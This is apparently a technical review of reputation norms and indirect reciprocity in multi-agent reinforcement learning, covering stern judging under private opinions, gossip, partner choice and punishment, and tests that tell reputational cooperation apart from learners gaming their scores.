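Dov helps Cara because he thinks she is good. Ben thinks Cara is bad, so he judges Dov to be bad for helping her, and Eli to be bad for helping Dov. Ben then refuses to help Dov. Ana thinks Dov is good, so she judges Ben to be bad for refusing. By the end, Ana and Ben each think the other is bad, although both have followed the norm exactly.

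Two observers who see the same act under stern judging agree about the donor only if they already agreed about the recipient. Let *A* be the share of agents they agree about, and suppose each misreads an act with probability ε. After they judge a new act, the chance that they agree about the donor is

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If ε is 5%, two observers who start with identical opinions agree on about 90% of agents after judging everyone once, and on less than 60% after judging everyone ten times. Eventually they agree only half the time, as they would by tossing coins.

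Simple standing limits the spread of disagreement because anyone who helps becomes good, whatever observers think of the recipient. A disagreement about the recipient leads to one about the donor only when the donor refuses to help. Image scoring ignores the recipient, so observers with the same error rate continue to agree on 90% of agents.

Disagreement also reduces a learner's incentive to help. Suppose a learner thinks its current partner is good, and its next partner, a discriminator, shares that opinion with probability *p*. Under stern judging, if the next partner sees the act correctly, helping is worth γ*b*(2*p* − 1) − *c* more than refusing. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, helping is worthwhile only if *p* is above 61%.

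### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight strategies in populations of imitators, not reinforcement learners. Each player had its own opinion of every other player, saw 90% of the encounters it wasn't involved in, and misread 5% of the acts it saw. The benefit of helping was five times the cost. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), includes the full results.

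In one set of simulations, a third of the players followed one of the leading eight strategies, a third always helped and a third always defected. In another, 50 players could switch between these three strategies by imitating one another. The table shows whom the followers of each leading-eight strategy considered good in the first set, and how common that strategy was in the second.

| Strategy | Own kind considered good | Defectors considered good | Share of the population over time |
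|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | Under 1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | Under 1% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Players using stern judging could no longer tell cooperators from defectors. Under simple standing, a defector can earn a good reputation by refusing to help another defector. The more defectors there are, the easier this becomes, so simple standing could not displace them once they were common. The 50% for L8 is misleading, because its followers ended up thinking everyone was bad and never helped, which made them equivalent to defectors.

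Only consistent standing did well against both alternatives. Unlike stern judging, it requires a bad donor who meets a bad recipient to help in order to become good again. Even so, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Consistent standing is also less secure than its 89% share suggests, because the simulation included only those two alternatives. Hilbe and colleagues found that a variant that condemns good donors for refusing bad recipients could invade when the benefit was between about 1.5 and 5 times the cost.

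They also calculated what happens after a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. Under four of the leading eight, the population always returns to a state in which everyone is good. Under the other four, including stern judging, it can split permanently into two camps that each help only their own members. When a member of one camp refuses to help a member of the other, the refuser's camp approves and the other camp disapproves, so both keep their opinions.

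These results are a reason to be cautious about stern judging. It worked best for Smit and Santos's tabular learners, but those learners all saw the same reputations, so their success doesn't show that stern judging would work with private opinions.

### Forgiveness, finer scores and gossip

One possible remedy is to make agents more forgiving. Schmid, Shati and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary model in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021). Players sometimes helped when their norm required them to refuse, or gave someone a good reputation when it required a bad one. The extra help sometimes raised cooperation slightly, but the leading eight still failed to evolve. Forgiving judgements always made things worse, because each player forgave at random, which created new disagreements.

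Numerical scores worked better than the labels "good" and "bad". Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced these labels with a score and a threshold. If the threshold is 0, an observer who misreads one act might lower an agent's score from 3 to 2, but would still consider the agent good. Four of the leading eight could then sustain high cooperation despite considerable noise. This too is an evolutionary result. Some learning agents, such as COOPER's, use graded scores, but not in combination with the leading eight.

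The evidence that gossip helps learners cooperate is stronger, since COOPER's deep learners cooperated less when Song and colleagues removed its gossip module. Evolutionary theorists have asked how much gossip a population needs before its opinions agree enough to stabilise cooperation. Wu and Silva instead varied how far gossip travels among deep Q-learners, which average their opinions with those of nearby agents.

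In Wu and Silva's prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in random groups of five. An agent's opinion of another rose when the other cooperated and fell when the other defected while the agent itself cooperated. Agents cooperated about 95% of the time whether gossip stayed local or reached everyone, and always defected when there were no reputations.

Wu and Silva report no version of this game with reputations but no gossip, so their results don't show that gossip was necessary. The agents also received an intrinsic reward equal to their average reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1. Moving from the worst reputation to the best added 2 points per round, while defecting gained only 1 point, so cooperating could be worthwhile even if no other agent responded to reputations.

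Wu and Silva tested reputations without gossip in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. The average agent collected over 110 apples with reputations, with or without gossip, and about 50 without them. Gossip made harvesting more sustainable and more consistent between runs, but the apples were shared less equally when it reached everyone. Agents in Harvest can temporarily remove each other from the game, and Wu and Silva suggest that the whole population targeted agents with bad reputations.

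The Harvest agents received the same intrinsic reward, which the program calculated from the whole population's opinions even when agents didn't gossip. The version without gossip therefore had private opinions but a central measure of reputation.

### Uncertainty about what helping is worth

Agents can also be wrong about the game they are playing. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied agents that don't know exactly how far their interests align. Each of two players has four coins and invests all or none of them. The program multiplies the invested coins by a factor *f* and divides the result equally. Investing costs a player 4 − 2*f* coins and gives its partner 2*f*. At *f* = 1.5, this is a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Above *f* = 2, investing is profitable whatever the partner does.

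Orzan and colleagues trained ten deep Q-learners, with tabular Q-learners for comparison. In each of 10,000 training epochs, two randomly chosen agents played 200 rounds together. A central system assigned public reputations by stern judging when *f* was at least 1 and left them unchanged when it was lower. Agents saw their partner's reputation and a reading of *f*, to which the program could add random noise with a standard deviation of 2. This noise was large because the true value ranged only from 0.5 to 3.5 in training.

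The table shows how often the deep learners invested. The last column is a benchmark calculated for this comparison, based on a selfish player that ignores reputations. Such a player does best by investing whenever its noisy reading is above 2.

| *f* | Exact reading, no reputations | Noisy reading, no reputations | Noisy reading, reputations | Best selfish rule with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
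| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 77% |

Reputations roughly doubled cooperation at *f* = 1.5, where indirect reciprocity could be useful. But the agents still invested no more often than they would have under the selfish rule, assuming their evaluation used the same noisy readings. The reputations may have helped them learn when investing was profitable, rather than leading them to invest to protect their standing.

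The reputation system also penalized honest mistakes, because it judged agents by the true value of *f*, which they could not see. An agent that read *f* as 0 when it was 1.5, and sensibly kept its coins, could get a bad reputation.

Adding fixed agents that followed the norm raised cooperation even where it was wasteful. When fixed agents made up 90% of the population, the investment rate was 98% at *f* = 1, where mutual investment gains nothing, and 45% at *f* = 0.5, where it halves the players' coins. The 98% rate is hard to explain, because fixed agents with noisy readings should have refused about half the time at *f* = 1. Adding an intrinsic reward based on an agent playing against itself reduced the rate at *f* = 0.5 from 45% to 13%.

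Without noise, reputations were enough for the tabular learners to cooperate at *f* = 1.5. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had mostly defected. Orzan and colleagues attribute the contrast to a smaller difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But the benefit-to-cost ratio was only 3, compared with 5 in the earlier experiment, which should make cooperation harder. The long runs of games with the same partner and the lower exploration rate (1% instead of 10%) seem more likely explanations.

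### Choosing a partner

If agents can choose whom they play with, an agent with a bad score may lose partners as well as help. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents need to know about each other for this to work. In each round, each of 30 agents chose a partner for a prisoner's dilemma, and the chosen agent could not refuse. Agents used a deep Q-network to choose partners and a small Q-table to decide whether to cooperate.

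Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. A defector playing a cooperator got 4, and the cooperator got nothing. A defector could always choose a cooperator and try to exploit it. But agents were chosen once per round on average, and each additional game with another cooperator was worth 3 points. An agent that gained 1 point by exploiting its chosen partner could lose more if others chose it less often.

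Each agent remembered only the last action it had seen from each of the others. When agents relied only on what they saw in their own games, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when chosen agents also updated their partner-selection networks after a game. Leung and colleagues then had one random bystander watch each game, and mutual cooperation rose above 90%. With 50 agents it fell to about 85%, but adding a second bystander brought it back above 90%.

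With 30 agents, each bystander had about a 1 in 28 chance of watching a given game. This is much lower than *q*, the chance of knowing a partner's score, because agents remember what they see until they see something newer. Agents record only actions, so a disagreement about one agent doesn't directly change how they judge another. The disagreement can still spread through behaviour if an agent defects against someone it wrongly considers a defector and a bystander sees the defection.

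The comparison isolates the effect of information from third parties, since the agents could choose their partners with or without bystanders, but it doesn't show that choice alone produced the cooperation. Most agents eventually learned a form of tit for tat, copying their partner's last recorded action. Defectors could still choose these agents but no longer gained much by doing so. When agents explored at a rate of 5% instead of 1%, more of them became unconditional cooperators and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

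### Scores, selection and punishment

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) combined partner choice with punishment. Their populations had five deep Q-learners, each with separate networks for choosing a partner, playing a prisoner's dilemma and punishing. Partners played ten rounds together, and again a chosen agent could not refuse.

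All agents saw the same accurate scores. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's score and defecting subtracted 1. Punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. In direct punishment, the players could punish each other after a game, while in third-party punishment, uninvolved agents could punish them.

Scores alone did not produce cooperation. Adding partner choice and punishment didn't help either when punishing a defector cost the punisher 3 points overall, because the agents never learned to punish. When Dasgupta and Musolesi increased the reward for punishing a defector, so that the punisher gained 2 points overall, cooperation emerged in all six versions of the experiment:

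| Punishment | Partners | Scores visible when playing | Scores visible when choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Random | No | – | Cooperation, with some fluctuations |
| Direct | Chosen | No | Yes | Slightly more cooperation, and steadier |
| Third-party | Random | Yes | – | More cooperation than with direct punishment |
| Third-party | Chosen | Yes | Yes | Similar, but slightly slower to emerge |
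| Both | Random | Yes | – | Among the highest and fastest |
| Both | Chosen | Yes | Yes | Similar, but slightly slower to emerge |

The first two rows show the effect of scores most clearly. With direct punishment and random partners, agents learned to cooperate without ever seeing scores. Letting them choose partners by score helped only modestly. Cooperation in these experiments therefore depended mainly on the reward for punishing defectors, not on reputation.

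The scores were also an imperfect guide to who cooperated. An agent that defected and then punished another defector gained 1 point of reputation overall, the same as an agent that cooperated and punished nobody. Even so, in all three versions with partner choice, the agents learned to choose mostly cooperators.

Direct punishment with partner choice produced the highest total reward, because agents punished less once most of them cooperated. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned least, because their agents had twice as many chances to punish cooperators by mistake.

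### Being able to refuse

Neither experiment tests what happens when an agent can refuse to play. That option could make a bad score much more harmful to the agent that has it. Under image scoring, an agent among discriminators that refuses to help once loses only 4.5 points in future benefits, because it can restore its score by helping its next partner. This figure assumes that both players act at once, all scores are visible, *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9.

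If the others instead refuse to play with anyone who has a bad score, the agent never gets that chance. It earns nothing from then on instead of 4 points per meeting, a discounted loss of 36 points. This strongly deters defection, but an accidental defection leads to the same loss, so agents would need another way to recover.

Letting agents refuse games could also fix the main weakness of image scoring. A discriminator could avoid defectors without damaging its reputation if declining a game left its score unchanged. Declining would be better than playing if fewer than one in five partners with bad scores would help, because the expected gain from the 5-point benefit would then be less than the cost of helping.

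To separate this effect from that of scores, an experiment would need four versions of the same game, with and without visible scores, and with and without the right to refuse. All four would have to assign partners at random, so that cooperators could not gain by being chosen more often.

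## Telling reputational cooperation from gaming the score

A high cooperation rate does not show why agents cooperate. Three cases can look alike from the outside:

- In reputational cooperation, an agent helps because helping earns a good score, and a good score brings later help worth more than the cost.
- In gaming the score, an agent keeps its score just good enough to receive help, and refuses partners who deserve help under the norm whenever a refusal is cheap.
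- In cooperation from another cause, an agent would go on helping even if its score made no difference to how others treated it.

A selfish learner aims to maximise its own payoff whether it games its score or cooperates for its reputation. Which it does depends on whether helping reduces that payoff less than other ways of keeping a good score.

Repeated meetings are the most familiar cause of cooperation other than reputation. Geng and colleagues had two tabular learners play a repeated donation game without scores, each remembering only the last round. The learners settled on win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy in which a player helps if both players did the same thing in the last round and refuses otherwise. This strategy is stable if γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*), a threshold of 0.25 when *b* = 5 and *c* = 1.

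A shared environment can have the same effect. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, any refusal lowers the benefit of helping in the next round from *b*<sub>A</sub> to *b*<sub>B</sub>, and mutual help restores it. Always helping is stable if γ > *c*/(*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>), even though the agents know nothing about each other. With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, any γ above one third is enough. Games such as Clean Up and Harvest have a similar structure, so reputation may contribute little to cooperation in them.

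### Refusing every second time

The fixed-strategy agents in Song and colleagues' experiments use a scoring rule that is easy to game. Cooperation adds 0.25 to an agent's score, defection subtracts 0.25, and the score stays between −1 and 1. Some of these agents help anyone whose score is above 0.5 and refuse everyone else.

Suppose that all of an agent's partners follow this rule and share one public score for it, starting at 0. Helping costs 0.3 and brings the recipient 0.5, and both players act at once. The agent can proceed like this:

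| Encounter | Score before | Agent's action | Does the partner help? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Helps | No | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Helps | No | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Helps | No | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Helps | Yes | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | Refuses | Yes | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | Helps | Yes | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1 | Refuses | Yes | 0.5 |

From the fourth encounter on, the agent's score stays between 0.75 and 1. It always receives help but gives it only half the time, so it earns an average of 0.35 per encounter, compared with 0.2 for an agent that always helps. Leimar and Hammerstein warned in 2001 about this kind of player, which helps only when its own score needs improving.

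An agent that keeps its score above 0.5 cannot refuse more than half the time in the long run, because each refusal lowers the score by as much as one act of help raises it. A lower threshold would let it refuse several times in a row, but not more often overall. A larger penalty would discourage refusals more effectively. If a refusal lowered the score by 0.5, an agent with a full score would drop to 0.5 and lose its next partner's help. It would save 0.3 by refusing but lose help worth 0.5.

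This example is a simplified deduction that ignores gossip, and Song and colleagues did not observe it. In their experiments, each partner keeps its own score for the agent, and a pair meets only five or six times per episode. Without gossip, an agent would have to earn a good score from each partner separately. Even with perfectly timed refusals, it would lose 0.2 points over five meetings with a partner and gain 0.3 over six. Earning a good score therefore reliably benefits the agent only if gossip spreads that score from one partner to the next. Gossip also spreads news of refusals, but since it treats gains and losses alike, it doesn't by itself remove the advantage of alternating.

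### What stern judging prevents

Stern judging with only two public reputations, good and bad, prevents this kind of gaming. An agent that refuses a good partner becomes bad immediately, however often it helped before, and its next partner refuses it. With the same payoffs, the agent saves 0.3 by refusing but loses almost 0.5 as a result.

Having only two reputations accounts for much of this effect, because an agent can't build up extra good standing that would let it refuse to help and still be considered good. Image scoring with two scores would prevent alternation in the same way. Stern judging also restricts how an agent can repair its reputation after a refusal, because helping a bad partner doesn't restore it.

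Some gaming remains possible because an agent can earn a good reputation without helping anyone, by refusing bad partners. If reputations are only good or bad, an agent that refuses everyone loses its good reputation as soon as it meets a good partner. A graded version of stern judging would be more vulnerable, because the agent could save up points by refusing bad partners. If half its partners were bad and every judgement moved its score by the same amount, its score would not tend to fall even if it refused everyone. An agent that could predict which encounters observers would miss could also refuse to help in those.

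### Evidence that learners exploit reputation rules

There is little direct evidence of such exploitation. In the clearest case, Lin and colleagues trained one deep learner to play a prisoner's dilemma with two fixed partners that used stern judging. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0.

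Over ten runs, the learner averaged 3.62 points per round, more than it could have earned through mutual cooperation. Lin and colleagues explain that it periodically defected against partners in good standing and collected the 5 points before its reputation suffered. It must have defected against a cooperating partner in at least 31% of rounds to average 3.62, since no other outcome pays more than 3.

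Stern judging did not prevent this, probably because an agent's reputation in Lin and colleagues' model combines many past judgements instead of only the latest one. If reputation is a plain average, an agent that defects in 31% of rounds against good partners still has a score of about 0.7 out of 1, which is well within the good range, much like the alternating agent's score.

The result is narrow because the partners could not change their strategies and the same three agents kept meeting. Lin and colleagues also don't report when the learner defected. Their method calculates how each action will affect the learner's reputation, so it may find opportunities that ordinary learners would miss. They present the result as evidence that the method works in games with discrete actions, and do not explore it as a weakness of the norm.

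Agents can also game scores through the ratings they give others. Lin and colleagues trained a learner to rate donors in a donation game but kept its donation rule fixed, so it always gave more to partners with better scores. Its partners followed the same donation rule and rated donors honestly. The learner came to give everyone the top rating, whatever they had donated. Higher scores led everyone to donate more, and the learner received some of the extra donations. This inflation did little harm because the group contained no defectors, but ratings like these would hide defectors completely. When its partners used simple standing or stern judging, the learner's ratings stayed close to honest.

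Song and colleagues' test of misreported scores shows that manipulation can harm the group, but not how much any individual gained from it.

Gaming may be more common than these few examples suggest, because average cooperation rates can hide it. A rate of 50% could come from a population in which every agent alternates between helping and refusing, or from one in which half the agents always help and the other half never do.

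### COOPER among fixed strategies

Song and colleagues also tested how a single COOPER agent, a deep learner, behaves among nine agents with fixed strategies. In one group, all nine helped only agents with scores above 0.5. On their own, such agents end up defecting because their scores all start at 0. COOPER helped often enough to raise its score above 0.5, so its partners started helping it. It then gave them better scores, which spread as gossip, so they began to help each other too.

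Song and colleagues report that COOPER kept a high cooperation rate in this group. It apparently did not learn to alternate, although the simplified calculation suggests that alternating would have earned a higher payoff.

Another, more varied group contained two unconditional helpers, two agents with a threshold of 0.5, and five that played tit for tat but refused anyone with a score below 0.25. COOPER cooperated often with the threshold and tit-for-tat players, and slightly less often with the unconditional helpers. Song and colleagues conclude that it exploited the unconditional helpers a little, but held back because always defecting against them would have damaged its reputation with the others.

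The design doesn't prove that motive, because Song and colleagues did not test this group without gossip. They have no comparison with a COOPER agent whose refusals are known only to itself and the unconditional helpers.

The scoring rule also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. Two of COOPER's nine partners are unconditional helpers, so always refusing them would mean refusing in 22% of encounters. With a single public score and partners in random order, COOPER's score would still be above 0.5 about 92% of the time in the long run. COOPER would save 0.067 points per encounter and lose only about 0.01 from other players refusing to help it. Concern for its reputation should therefore have allowed much more exploitation than Song and colleagues observed. The calculation overstates the benefit of refusing early in an episode, when all scores are near zero, and it again ignores private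 scores and gossip.

COOPER may instead have had difficulty treating the unconditional helpers differently. In these experiments the conformity term pulled its scores towards its neighbours' average, and those neighbours had good reason to rate unconditional helpers as highly as other cooperators. COOPER did learn different scores for the three types, so this can be only part of the explanation. A better test would stop the unconditional helpers from passing on their ratings and then retrain COOPER. If reputation was keeping COOPER from refusing them, it should then refuse them much more often.

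### When the judges are also the partners

The distinction between direct and indirect reciprocity breaks down when the agents who score someone are also its regular partners.

This happens on Ren and colleagues' lattice, where an agent's only partners are the four neighbours who rate it. The agent treats all four alike, so each neighbour's own game already shows how the agent treated the other three, and the score adds only a longer memory. A neighbour that defects against an agent with a bad score may simply be responding to how that agent treated it in earlier games.

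Direct reciprocity does not fully explain the cooperation, because agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions never cooperated in the two prisoner's dilemmas that Ren and colleagues compared. Reputation helped, but it may have done so by giving agents a longer memory rather than information from third parties. These two explanations would predict different results if each agent's ratings came from agents that never play with it.

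Repeated meetings also make it hard to attribute cooperation to reputation in COOPER's self-play experiments, where agents remember their last two encounters with each partner. At a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, win-stay, lose-shift cannot explain the cooperation, because it would need a discount factor above 1.5. But agents with this memory can punish for longer. If both players refuse to cooperate at the two meetings after a defection, and meetings are about nine steps apart, the defector loses about 0.35 points after discounting, slightly more than the 0.3 it saved. Direct reciprocity could therefore support cooperation without any gossip.

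Leung and colleagues compared partner choice with and without bystanders. Their comparison avoids this problem because agents could meet the same partners again in both versions.

### Tests

Several changes to an experiment can help separate the three cases. The table shows what should happen to cooperation after each change if the agents keep learning.

| Change | Reputational cooperation | Gaming the score | Another cause |
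|---|---|---|---|
| Hide or scramble scores | Falls | Falls | Continues |
| Make agents anonymous | Falls | Falls | Continues, unless agents need to recognise partners |
| Use a norm that ignores behaviour | Falls | Falls | Continues |
| Prevent repeat meetings | Continues | Continues | Falls if partners were repaying each other |
| Remove the added reward | Continues | Continues | Falls if that reward was the cause |
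| Give an agent more score than it needs | Continues | Falls | Continues |

A test that hides or scrambles scores needs to let the agent keep learning afterwards. A trained policy stays the same until it is updated, so the agent may go on helping for some time after its score has stopped mattering. A sudden fall in helping right after the change can also mislead, because a neural network may behave erratically when an input disappears. Scrambling is therefore safer than hiding, since the network still receives scores of the usual kind.

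Hughes and colleagues consider anonymity a demanding test. They argue that other learning models of cooperation in Clean Up would not predict the effect of anonymity that they found in people, partly because several of those models reward agents for how the group does overall. An agent rewarded this way does not need to know who did what.

One model on their list may be an exception. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) describes deep reinforcement learning agents whose training rewards depended on other agents' results to a random and uncertain degree. Some of these agents learned to treat partners differently according to how those partners had treated others, which they could not have done if their partners were anonymous.

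The evidence for that comes from a test called the Hold Out game, in which an agent meets a new partner who has already played with others. The two have no shared history, so direct reciprocity cannot explain how the agent treats its partner. Only agents trained with both uncertainty about social preferences and many games against earlier policies learned any form of reputation system. According to the paper, the Hold Out game alone doesn't show whether agents track reputations over many steps. The game shows how agents respond to someone else's record, but not whether they help in order to improve their own.

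Lin and colleagues limited repeat meetings by having each of three agents donate once to each of the others. Against partners using stern judging, the learner earned 73% of the payoff from full cooperation with or without this limit. With simple standing, the figure fell from 91% to 70% under the limit. Always refusing would have earned 56%, so the learner still gained from its reputation. However, every pair still met twice, once in each role, so a partner could return help directly. A larger group in which each pair meets only once would rule this out.

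The next table applies the tests to the main studies for which the comparison is informative.

| Study | Learners | Scores hidden or uninformative | Repeat meetings prevented | Added reward removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Tabular | Yes, and fixed discriminators then had no effect | Agents could not recognise partners | Yes, and 20% fixed discriminators still produced cooperation |
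| Geng and colleagues | Tabular | In the equations, where helping stops paying | Agents could not recognise partners | None to remove |
| Li and colleagues | Tabular | Agents never used scores to choose actions | No, fixed neighbours | Yes, and cooperation fell markedly |
| McKee and colleagues | Deep | Yes, and anonymous agents cleaned less | No, groups stayed together during a round | Anonymity weakened it |
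| Ren and colleagues | Deep | Yes, and cooperation vanished in the prisoner's dilemma | In one variant, which kept the added reward | Yes, and cooperation survived only in the easier prisoner's dilemma |
| Song and colleagues | Deep | Partly, and cooperation fell without gossip | No, about five meetings per pair | None in self-play |
| Lin and colleagues | Deep, one learner | No comparison reported | Mostly, with the results above | None to remove |
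| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Deep | Yes, and agents still cooperated | No, ten rounds per partner | Cooperation failed when punishing defectors was costly |

The best evidence of reputational cooperation comes from tabular learners. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents saw only labels, so they couldn't repay particular partners. Reputations had only two values, so agents also couldn't build up a high score and then defect without losing their good reputation. They learned to cooperate only when labels reflected behaviour and some of their partners were fixed discriminators, which could not learn to defect. Chiva Gil's 500 tabular learners cooperated under stern judging without such partners, and their cooperation collapsed under a norm that labels everyone bad.

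The results of Li and colleagues and of Dasgupta and Musolesi point clearly to another cause, as do those of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents never see a reputation when they choose an action.

The deep-learning studies with many learners are less conclusive, because the judges in Ren and colleagues' study were also partners and the agents in Song and colleagues' study met repeatedly. Either experiment would be more convincing if it combined selfish rewards, partners who never meet again, and a comparison with scrambled scores.

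Even that combination would not detect gaming, because an agent that games its score also needs the score to matter. To detect gaming, researchers would have to set an agent's score to different levels and record how often it refuses good partners at each. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, an alternating agent refuses at a score of 1 and helps at 0.75, while an agent that always helps does so at both scores.
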